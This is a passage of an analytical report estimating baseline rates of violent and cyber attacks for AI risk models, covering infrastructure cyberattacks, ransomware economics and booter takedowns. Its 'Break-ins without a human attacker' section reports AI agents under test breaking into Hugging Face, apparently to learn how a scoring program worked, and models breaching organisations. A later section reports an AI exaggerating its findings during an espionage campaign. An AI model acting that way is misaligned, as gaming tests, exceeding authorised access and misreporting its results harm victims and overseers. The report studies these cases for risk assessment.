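The companies can't answer it alone, because they rarely learn what a user does after logging off. Suppose a company has 500 million users, of whom 50 are preparing attacks. Its software flags 40 of the 50, along with one in every 100,000 of the others. Of the roughly 5,040 people flagged, fewer than one in a hundred is preparing an attack. If the company reported everyone flagged, police would spend nearly all their time on people who were writing thrillers or were temporarily upset. If it reported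 only explicit and imminent threats, it would miss people like Van Rootselaar.

A random sample would be enough for a rough estimate. If police investigated 500 of the flagged users and found four who were preparing attacks, the estimate for the whole group would be about 40, with a 95 per cent range from roughly 11 to 103. But police would also have investigated 496 people who had done nothing wrong, so researchers might have to rely on cases that companies had already referred. Those cases would overstate the share of attackers, because reviewers would have picked them for looking dangerous.

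Even simple totals would help if companies published them regularly: how many users they flagged for planning violence, how many they referred to police, what kinds of weapon were involved, and how many of those referred had taken a real step toward an attack. The flagging rules would have to stay the same for the totals to be comparable from year to year. The rules will probably change after Tumbler Ridge, and a company might then count more dangerous users only because it is looking harder, as may have happened with the FBI's count of nihilistic extremists.

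Chat logs are also dated, so they can show whether a user described a plan before the chatbot encouraged it or only afterwards, which bears directly on claims like the one in the Gavalas lawsuit. A user may have thought of a plan before mentioning it, but a long record of harmless conversation that turns violent only after a chatbot's prompting would be much better evidence for such a claim than anything now public.

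Companies might also learn how determined would-be attackers are when they tighten their refusals. If the people they refuse drop the subject, easier answers were probably drawing some of them in, but if those people turn to another company's chatbot, they were already determined. A single company can't tell which happened, because in both cases it only sees the user stop asking. Terrorist groups do switch between chatbots, according to Daniel Byman in NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*. GNET (2026) finds little or no integrated assessment of terrorist threats across Western governments and AI companies, which suggests that nobody can follow a user from one service to the next.

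Company records could also help estimate how many plotters police never find. Chat logs would make a better second list for capture–recapture than press reports, because they exist whether or not anyone is arrested.

The estimate would still leave out anyone who avoided commercial chatbots. Users can download open models, strip out the safeguards and run them on their own computers, where no company sees the conversation. Two such models in Tech Against Terrorism's test complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. People who go to that trouble are likely to be more patient and careful than most, and someone would need the same qualities to make a biological weapon.

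## How often cyberattacks have damaged critical infrastructure

Hackers break into computers thousands of times a year, but they have rarely used that access to cut off a city's power or wreck machinery. Estimates of how often these attacks happen can vary more than a hundredfold depending on what the analyst counts.

Espionage means copying information in secret. Extortion means locking a victim's files, or threatening to publish them, and demanding money. Disruption stops a service for a while. Data destruction wipes or corrupts files, so the victim has to rebuild its systems. Physical damage means that equipment breaks or people get hurt, usually because hackers tampered with industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery. An attack can be more than one type. For example, ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays, is both extortion and disruption.

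### What the databases include

The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database, a broad public list, held 16,382 events from 2014 to early 2026, or about 1,350 a year, according to Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn in *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*. The database includes only events with an identifiable victim and a visible effect, so it leaves out failed intrusions. Its total therefore measures successful attacks (N × P in the risk product), not attempts (N).

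Theft of information is the most common type of event. Criminals account for 74.5 per cent of events and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause, for 13.2 per cent. States, terrorists, hobbyists and unidentified attackers account for the remaining 12.3 per cent. *Classifying Cyber Events* (Harry and Gallagher, 2018) first applied the coding scheme to 2,431 events. The scheme counts both a website flooded with traffic and a damaged machine as disruptive. Coders have recorded the severity of disruption only since 2025, so the earlier totals for disruptive events are little help in estimating how often attacks damaged infrastructure.

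Researchers also changed how they find events in January 2025, when they added a service that monitors news in more than 65 languages. The American share of events then fell from 48.8 to 36.9 per cent. If the number of American events stayed the same, the new method finds about a third more events worldwide, an increase that an analyst unaware of the change would mistake for a surge in attacks.

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) focuses on incidents that matter for politics or security. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* lists 3,416 that began between 2000 and 2024, or about 137 a year, which is a tenth of the Maryland rate. According to its *Methodology*, coders revise their judgements of how intense an incident was and who was responsible as evidence comes in, so a count of severe incidents can change years later.

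The best rule for counting attempts may be the one in the CyberPeace Institute's *Data & Methodology*, which covers the war in Ukraine and defines an incident by what the attacker intended. But intentions are harder to establish than effects, and victims have little reason to publicise a failed attack.

Security companies publish most counts of attacks on industry. Dragos, which sells protection for industrial networks, counted 1,693 ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in 2024. Waterfall Security, which sells similar products, counted 76 attacks that year with physical consequences, such as a halted production line. Both companies benefit when customers think the danger is large, which gives them a reason to define attacks broadly. But they also investigate incidents that never reach the news, so their figures are still useful. Most of Waterfall's cases were ransomware. In many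 ransomware attacks, nobody touches the industrial controls, and the victim shuts down its own plant after losing its office computers.

### The main cases

The table lists the best-known destructive or disruptive attacks, with a few less famous ones that affect the rate.

| Date | Target | Attributed to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Iranian uranium enrichment plant (Stuxnet) | United States and Israel | About 1,000 centrifuges damaged |
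| December 2015 | Ukrainian power distributors | Russia | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| December 2016 | Kyiv substation | Russia | Part of the city without power for about an hour |
| 2017 | Saudi petrochemical plant (Triton) | Russia | Safety system compromised, plant shut down, no explosion |
| June 2017 | Ukrainian businesses, then companies worldwide (NotPetya) | Russia | Data wiped, about $10 billion in damage |
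| May 2021 | Colonial Pipeline, United States | DarkSide, a criminal group | East coast fuel pipeline closed for several days |
| April 2022 | Ukrainian grid | Russia | Defenders stopped the attack |
| October 2022 | Ukrainian grid | Russia | Power cut during missile strikes |
| January 2024 | Heating company in Lviv, Ukraine | No public attribution | More than 600 buildings without heating for about two days |
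| December 2025 | Polish energy system | Russia | Controllers damaged at wind and solar farms, no loss of power |

The Polish attack hit about 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating power, and security software blocked the destructive program at the heating plant. Investigators disagree about which Russian intelligence service was responsible. The hackers ruined the software inside some controllers but broke no heavy machinery, so whether the attack caused physical damage depends on the definition.

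In January 2026, much of Caracas lost power while American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump hinted that American technical expertise had caused the outage, and American officials told the New York Times that a cyberattack was responsible. It is unclear from public accounts how much of the blackout came from hacking rather than bombing, so the case is a probable addition to the list.

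### Two yearly rates

A narrow definition counts only attacks in which hackers tampered with industrial controls and could have cut off service to thousands of people or wrecked a plant, whether or not they succeeded. Eight of the ten cases in the table qualify. The attackers in the other two, NotPetya and Colonial Pipeline, reached only business computers. Eight attempts in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 is a rate of 0.47 a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to 0.9. Including poorly documented cases, such as reported damage to a German steelworks in 2014 and an Iranian one in 2022, would raise the rate to about 0.6.

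A broad definition counts every cyberattack that interrupted physical operations, whether directly or indirectly. The best available figure under this definition is Waterfall's count of 76 attacks in 2024, about 160 times the annual rate under the narrow definition.

| What is counted | Cases | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Any event with a victim and an effect (Maryland) | 16,382 since 2014 | 1,350 |
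| Politically or security-relevant incidents (EuRepoC) | 3,416 in 2000–2024 | 137 |
| Attacks that interrupted physical operations (Waterfall) | 76 in 2024 | 76 |
| Serious attempts through industrial controls | 8 in 2009–2025 | 0.47 |
| Attempts that cut off power or heating | 4 in 2009–2025 | 0.24 |
| Clear destruction of heavy machinery | 1 in 2009–2025 | 0.06 |

The broad rate is suited to forecasting ransomware, and the narrow rate is suited to forecasting deliberate sabotage. Multiplying 76 attempts a year by the harm from a regional blackout would badly overstate the risk, because almost none of those attackers were trying to cause a blackout.

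Even the narrow rate is a poor guide to who else might attack, because it mostly reflects one government's decisions. Investigators attribute six of the eight attempts to Russia, and four of those six were against Ukraine.

The attacks were also much smaller than those considered in AI risk estimates. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion in damage would take a week-long blackout for about 100 million people, some 10,000 times the disruption from the worst grid cyberattack so far. The 2015 attack on Ukraine gives a similar ratio. At most 225,000 customers lost power for six hours, or 1.35 million customer-hours, compared with 16.8 billion person-hours in GovAI's scenario. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a forum post on the same threat, also notes that states struggle with far smaller attacks. By the rule of three, 17 years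 without a catastrophic attack on a grid rule out only rates above about 18 per cent a year.

### Why able states hold back

Several governments could probably have done more damage than they have. One reason they haven't is that a country that blacks out part of the United States risks sanctions, a retaliatory cyberattack, or war. Two of the nine risk scenarios that Murray and colleagues model involve sabotage of an electricity company, and both assume an attacker who wants to avoid full-scale retaliation. In the larger one, the attacker opens circuit breakers at about 30 substations and cuts power to about a million customers.

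Access to a utility is also more useful to a state if its hackers don't use it to attack. They can spy on the utility for years, but an attack reveals how they got in, and other utilities can close the same gap. A state may want to save the attack for a war. American agencies reported in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. They concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt those networks in a crisis, a practice known as prepositioning.

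Cyber weapons can also spread further than their makers intend. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, note that the makers of NotPetya designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it caused severe harm around the world. A state that is already at war may not need cyberattacks to damage infrastructure. Russia has destroyed far more of Ukraine's grid with missiles and drones than with malware.

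Prepositioning is hard to fit into an attempt rate. Volt Typhoon took real steps, but whether it means to cause serious harm depends on events that may never happen. Suppose a state has access to 20 utilities and there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a crisis in which it would attack all of them. The average is 0.1 attacks a year, but the attacks would all come at once, and 199 years out of 200 would have none. Counting prepositioning separately and multiplying it by the chance of a crisis is clearer than adding each intrusion to N, because it avoids treating years without attacks as evidence that nobody is willing to attack.

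### Whether criminals and terrorists would hold back

Most of these reasons don't apply to a terrorist group. It has no power grid of its own to lose, and it may want the retaliation. Continued access is also of little use to someone planning a single attack. The neo-Nazi plot against Baltimore's substations shows that some people already want to cause a blackout and have chosen rifles to do it. If hacking became easier than shooting, some of them might switch.

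Criminals have a different reason for restraint. Victims pay to get their systems back, so they have no reason to pay if those systems are destroyed. After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown drew in the US government, DarkSide said its goal was making money, "not creating problems for society". The statement was self-serving, but it was consistent with the group's incentives. This restraint doesn't prevent accidents. In 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States, cost its parent company about $3 billion. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's and New York's AI safety laws set the threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so extortion can cause harm on that scale even when nobody intends it.

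Halstead and Righetti think many people would launch destructive attacks if they could. Their evidence is the history of computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Security then improved, and the recent major worms have come from states. If individuals stopped because they lost the ability, they may still be willing. But many of the early worms did their damage by clogging networks, and some were written by teenagers who wanted attention, so releasing them shows recklessness more than a wish to destroy.

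A better test came in April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools made by the US National Security Agency. The tools gave outsiders a way into a vast number of Windows computers, and within two months attackers had used them in the two most damaging worms on record. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions of either could have cost around $100 billion. They conclude that the main obstacle to such attacks is the rarity of software flaws that let a worm spread by itself.

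Western governments blamed the two worst attacks that used the leaked tools, WannaCry and NotPetya, on North Korea and Russia respectively. Criminals used the same tools to secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, and no terrorist group is known to have built a destructive worm with them. This is modest evidence that non-state hackers preferred other uses of the tools to causing destruction. However, it comes from a single leak, and Microsoft had already published a fix, so later attackers had fewer vulnerable machines to target.

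GovAI finds no single technical obstacle of this kind to attacking the power grid, so a leaked tool or a capable AI system might add fewer attackers there than for worms.

### How the risk models set their baselines

Murray and colleagues work through one baseline in full, which covers ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees before AI gives attackers meaningful help. In their model, an "actor" is a criminal group of about ten people that rents its ransomware from a larger gang.

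The estimate starts with eight ransomware gangs. Three are assumed to have 150 affiliates each and five to have 50 each, for a total of 700 affiliates. About a third of these, rounded down to 200, are assumed to be groups of ten people. An estimated 40 per cent of these groups go after firms of the right size, 40 per cent of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29 per cent of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range from one to 40. The starting point may be too low, because another estimate on the same pages puts the number of gangs at about 80. If the other 72 had only ten affiliates each, the total number of affiliates would double.

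For attempts per group, they make three rough estimates:

- A group has the staff for about three attacks a week, or 150 a year.
- Past cases suggest three or four successful attacks per person per year. At a 10 per cent success rate, that makes about 35 attempts each, or 350 for a group of ten.
- A group that wants one ransom a month, with a 10 per cent chance of breaking in and a 30 per cent chance of payment, needs 400 attempts a year.

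The final estimate is 200, with a range from 75 to 500. The second estimate, 350 attempts per group, is less reliable than it looks. It rests partly on figures for the gang LockBit, whose roughly 190 affiliates each had about three victims a year. If each affiliate is a whole group, as the model defines it elsewhere, the estimate falls to 35. Criminal convictions in the same material support several successes per person, so 350 could still be right.

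The baseline for N is then 10 × 200, or 2,000 attempts a year. At a 10 per cent success rate, about 200 of these would succeed. N ranges from 75, with both inputs at their lowest values, to 20,000, with both at their highest.

An attempt here means launching an exploit against a vulnerable device. Murray and colleagues also cite 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, a figure that probably includes every scan or malicious email. Applying their 10 per cent success rate to it would imply 49 million successful attacks. They warn that data on failed attempts are sparse and advise against using their exact results for decisions. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a forum post about such models, doubts that anyone learns much by multiplying actors, attacks and chances of success. The calculation does at least help identify which assumption to debate.

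The infrastructure scenarios cover only attacks by highly capable institutions, such as state hacking units. That matches the record of past attacks, but it leaves out the criminals and terrorists whom AI might make capable of such attacks for the first time.

Halstead and Righetti do not estimate N separately. For each of five classes of attacker, they multiply the chance that the class is capable of building a destructive worm by the chance that at least one member would be willing to release it that year. The number of people is therefore part of the estimate of willingness. If each hacker has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is about 10 per cent in a class of 100 and about 63 per cent in a class of 1,000. They write that a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been better. The experts and forecasters they surveyed disagreed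 strongly about how willing states are to release such a worm, and no test of an AI system can settle that disagreement.

### Break-ins without a human attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident.

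These were real intrusions with victims, but nobody meant to cause serious harm, so they don't belong in N. Their frequency depends on how many tests companies run and how well they contain them, while N depends on how many people want to attack. Combining the two could make a busy year of testing look like a rise in malicious hackers. These incidents should also be measured per test or per hour of agent activity, instead of per million person-years.

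A workable rule is to count an attempt towards N only if a person intended the harm. If someone orders an agent to attack a hospital, that counts as the person's attempt, even if the agent does almost all the work. Incidents in which an agent breaks out of a test, or goes beyond what its operator authorised, belong on a separate list. Each episode should count once, because counting each agent separately would turn the Hugging Face attack into 700 attempts.

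Existing databases may not separate attacks that had no human attacker from attacks by people nobody has identified. The Hugging Face attack had a victim and an effect, which is all the Maryland rules require, but the database classifies attackers only as criminals, states, hacktivists, hobbyists, terrorists or undetermined. A coder would probably have to choose "undetermined" for this attack.

The test incidents still matter for other parts of a risk estimate. They are evidence of what an AI system can do against real defences, which is relevant to P if a malicious person gets hold of such a system. Incidents like these could also cause serious harm by accident, and that risk needs a separate rate.

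## Whether cheaper cyberattacks mean more cyberattacks

Cybercriminals sell one another tools, stolen passwords and complete attacks, often at advertised prices, and researchers can count many of the attacks that follow. Few other crimes are as useful for testing whether people attack more often when attacks get cheaper. The results are still hard to interpret, partly because the step that got cheaper is often not the one that limits the number of attacks.

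### Costs and bottlenecks

Cormac Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that it makes little sense to defend ordinary internet users against every technically possible attack. Criminals who want money have limited gains and real costs, and they must expect a profit. Adding the cost of the attack itself to the rule that Dugan and colleagues used for hijackers, a person attacks if

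p × G > c + q × F

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success, c is the cost in money and effort, q is the chance of being punished and F is how costly the punishment would be. Lowering c should tempt more people, but how many depends on how large c was to begin with.

Suppose a gang spends $10 to steal each bank password and takes $2,000 from each account it empties. It moves the money through "mules", people who let stolen money pass through their own accounts. It needs one mule per account and can find only 20 a month, so it takes $40,000 a month and spends $200 on passwords. If the cost of stealing a password halves, the gang saves $100 a month but still empties only 20 accounts. Finding 20 more mules a month would double its takings.

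Ransomware gangs have seen a similar change. Many buy access to company networks from specialists called initial access brokers. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. But the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis found only about $14 million in payments to these brokers in 2025, compared with about $820 million in ransoms. If those figures are roughly complete, even free access would have saved the gangs less than 2 per cent of what they collected in ransoms. The lower price may matter more to beginners, who have to pay for access before earning anything.

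### Why most criminals attack in bulk

Another of Herley's papers, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, examines why so few internet users lose money each year when so many neglect basic security. It distinguishes attacks that take about the same effort however many people they reach, such as a mass email, from attacks that take effort for each victim. Bulk attacks reach far more people, so a targeted attacker has to pick victims who are worth much more than average to compete. This is possible only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can tell who they are.

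Suppose a cyberattack on one person takes $200 of work and succeeds one time in ten. One person in 1,000 has $100,000 to steal, and the rest have nothing. An attacker who can recognise the rich people can expect to steal $10,000 per attempt on average, while one who can't can expect only $10, which is less than the attack costs.

If AI cut the work to $2 per person, attacking strangers at random would become profitable. Criminals could then make far more personalized attacks, even if nobody new took up crime. In Herley's terms, AI would turn a targeted attack into a scalable one.

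Criminals already target people whose value is easy to see. Coveware warns in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that gangs are studying the profile pages of senior partners at American law firms, then emailing and phoning them with tailored stories. It expects the campaign to affect most of the country's 100 largest law firms. Coveware sells help to ransomware victims, and it admits that the warning is meant to frighten.

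### Attacks for sale

In ransomware as a service, developers supply the malware and "affiliates" carry out the break-ins for a share of the ransom. Affiliates no longer have to write their own malware, but a gang that offers them better terms may only draw existing attackers from other gangs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026), the founder of a gang called The Gentlemen appears to have led a crew of affiliates for its rival Qilin until a dispute over money. He recruited former colleagues by offering them 90 per cent of each ransom instead of the usual 70 to 80.

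Most ransomware gangs run websites where they name victims and threaten to publish their data. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 166 victims named by a gang called The Gentlemen in the first quarter of the year, up from 40 in the previous quarter. The total for all gangs fell by 12 per cent over the same period. This suggests that The Gentlemen grew at least partly by taking affiliates from rivals, though a single quarter is weak evidence.

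Phishing kits, which contain ready-made copies of login pages, lowered the skill needed to steal passwords. LabHost, a service that police shut down in April 2024, charged an average of $249 a month and had about 10,000 users, according to Europol. Yet the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counted about 5 million phishing attacks in 2023 and 3.8 million in 2024, before the count rose again in early 2025. The group counts fake websites, so its figures don't reflect any increase in the number of people sent to each one.

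### When police close the shop

The best evidence on what happens when attacking gets harder comes from "booters", websites that knock a victim's computer offline by flooding it with traffic. A subscription typically costs $10 to $20 a month, and police believe many customers are minors. Online gamers often use booters to disconnect opponents.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), used decoy computers to count these attacks weekly. They estimated how far the count fell below its expected level after each police action, allowing for seasonal changes and a rising trend. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), used similar methods to study two later waves of website seizures.

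| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: large hacking forum bans booter adverts | −30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017: sentencing linked to the booter vDOS | −24% | 3 weeks |
| April 2018: police close Webstresser, then the largest booter | −21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018: sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other actions | −40% | 8 weeks |
| December 2018: FBI seizes 15 web addresses, three arrests | −32% | 10 weeks |
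| December 2022: police seize 49 web addresses | −20% to −40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| May 2023: police seize 13 more | Little or none | – |

The forum ban is the most informative of these cases because it mostly made booters harder to find. The extra effort cut attacks by nearly a third for three months. After the FBI's seizures, by contrast, some customers may have wanted to attack as much as before but had nowhere to buy an attack. Two of the three largest booters were gone, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market.

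Inconvenient payment methods may also have put off many customers. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of vDOS customers who had used PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the others may have gone to a different booter.

None of the effects lasted. More than half of the websites seized in December 2022 came back under new addresses, typically within a day. The returning sites drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than the originals, but the number of attacks still recovered. Vu and colleagues add that attacks often dip around Christmas, so the seizures may have had a smaller effect than the table suggests.

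From December 2017 to June 2018, British police ran Google adverts warning anyone in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing, while the number on American targets kept rising. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but growth resumed within months of the campaign's end. Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked because many customers had believed that using a booter was harmless and more or less legal. They doubt that customers were carefully weighing the risk of arrest.

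Police action can also provoke attacks. After Dutch police led the operation to close Webstresser, attacks on Dutch targets rose by 146 per cent for four weeks, presumably in revenge. People who attack out of anger may try harder when the authorities make attacking more difficult.

### More victims, but not more money

Ransomware gangs named more victims in the third quarter of 2026 than in any previous quarter. Check Point counted 2,830, nearly three times the 977 it counted in the first quarter of 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). Nord Security counted 2,894 for the third quarter of 2026. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports a third count of 2,627 claims, of which victims had confirmed only 247.

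The table shows official US figures from FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) alongside Chainalysis's worldwide estimates. The shares of victims who paid come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

| Year | Incidents that US financial firms reported | Share of victims who paid | Ransoms traced worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,206 | 79% | – |
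| 2023 | 1,512 | 72% | – |
| 2024 | 1,476 | 64% | $892 million |
| 2025 | – | 29% | $820 million so far |

Chainalysis expects its estimate of total ransomware payments for 2025 to reach about $900 million as it traces more payments. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, almost the same as its first estimate for 2025. Yet gangs named 50 per cent more victims in 2025. Fewer victims paid, but the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565.

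The fall in the share of victims who pay could also inflate the number of named victims, because gangs mainly name those who refuse. Suppose they name everyone who refuses and nobody who pays. In 2024, 1,000 attacks would then have produced 362 named victims. A 50 per cent rise would bring that to 543, which would take only about 760 attacks at the higher refusal rate of 2025. Attacks would therefore have fallen by about a quarter even as the published count of victims reached a record.

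That is an extreme case, since gangs also name some victims who later pay, invent others and repost old ones. The gang DeadLock listed most of its victims in one batch in July 2026, and many appear to date from earlier attacks. Even so, the number of attacks has probably grown by less than the number of victims listed on leak sites. FinCEN's figures have the opposite bias. Nearly all the reports it receives involve a payment, so its figures would miss much of any increase in attacks on companies that refuse to pay.

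FinCEN's figures also give a rough idea of what large police operations achieve. American authorities disrupted the BlackCat gang in December 2023, and American and British authorities disrupted LockBit in February 2024. Reported incidents fell only 2 per cent from 2023 to 2024, but payments fell by a third.

According to the formula, lower returns should discourage attackers. But in the short run, they may lead criminals who need a steady income to attack more. In one of Murray and colleagues' estimates, a group needs 400 attempts a year to collect one ransom a month. If half as many victims paid, it would need 800. The elasticity of attempts would then be negative until enough groups gave up.

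### What AI has changed so far

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported espionage campaign run largely by AI. A group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions. The AI also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work.

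The spies were presumably attackers already, so AI mainly let them do more with fewer people. The same is probably true of a criminal Anthropic had described three months earlier, who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That earlier report also described someone who seemed unable to write ransomware without AI but sold it for $400 to $1,200. That case comes closer to AI creating an attacker, and some of his customers may also be new attackers.

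Coker mentions a ransomware attack called JadePuffer that AI reportedly carried out from start to finish, and says AI may be one reason for the record number of victims. Another possible reason, according to researchers at Nord Security, is that many gangs now steal data without encrypting it, which is quicker and lets one group hit many victims at once. The researchers also say that police action held ransomware down in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Chainalysis's finding that claimed attacks rose by half that year.

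Attackers also exploit newly discovered software flaws faster than they used to. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. More than half of that fall had happened by 2022, before criminals had chatbots to help them. Faster exploitation raises an attack's chance of success more directly than it raises the number of attempts, because fewer victims have installed the fix by the time of the attack.

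#### Attackers, attempts and success

A rise in named victims could mean more attackers, more attempts by each attacker, or a better chance of success. These are hard to tell apart with public data. Check Point found 117 active ransomware brands in the third quarter of 2026, compared with just over 70 in the first, and 42 of the 117 had never named a victim before. Victims per brand fell from about 30 to 24. That looks like more attackers with slightly fewer victims each, but The Gentlemen's origins suggest that some new brands are old crews under new names.

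To measure attempts per attacker, researchers would have to follow individuals from one gang to the next, which usually requires records seized by police. To measure the chance of success, they would need to know how many attempts failed. If the number of victims rises by a third, a published list of victims can't show whether gangs made a third more attempts or made the same number and succeeded 12 per cent of the time instead of 9.

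AI companies can see some failed attacks. Anthropic knew how many organisations the spies had tried to enter and how many they had entered, but it could see this only for attackers using its own system. If several companies published such figures regularly, researchers could check whether the average attacker was trying more targets or succeeding more often. New accounts would still be a poor measure of new attackers, because criminals who lose one account can open another.

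Without such data, risk models rely on judgement. Murray and colleagues estimate that the AI systems available at the time of their study increased the total risk in seven of their nine scenarios, and that no single factor accounted for most of the increase. For most scenarios, the estimates came from language models simulating experts. Where human experts also gave estimates, they often predicted larger increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more frequent and more intense by 2027, but the forecast doesn't separate the causes either.

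### From stealing money to killing people

Nearly everyone would like more money, so a cheaper way to steal it can tempt a great many people. Someone who wants mass death doesn't need to make a profit, and may not care about punishment if he expects to die. For him the formula reduces to p × G > c, and AI could change his decision by raising p and lowering c. But almost everyone else would regard the deaths as a terrible loss, so their G is negative and no reduction in c would lead them to attack. Cybercrime data can't show how many people have a positive G that is just too small to justify the effort, which is the number that matters for N.

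The bottleneck argument does apply to cyberattacks. As in Sandberg and Nelson's model, help with the easier steps does little for an attacker who still faces one very hard step.

Ransomware spread partly because a developer could sell the same software to hundreds of affiliates. A seller of pathogens would have very few customers, and any of them might be an undercover agent. So a market is unlikely to make biological attacks easier for unskilled criminals, as it did with hacking, although an AI system could provide some of the same help without a market.

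The booter evidence may apply even less. A teenager who gives up on a $20 attack because PayPal no longer works has little in common with someone prepared to spend months in a home laboratory. Hacktivists would be a somewhat better comparison, since they aren't after money, and researchers could check whether they attack more when their tools get cheaper. But most hacktivists want attention, so even a strong response to price among them would be weak evidence about people who want to kill.
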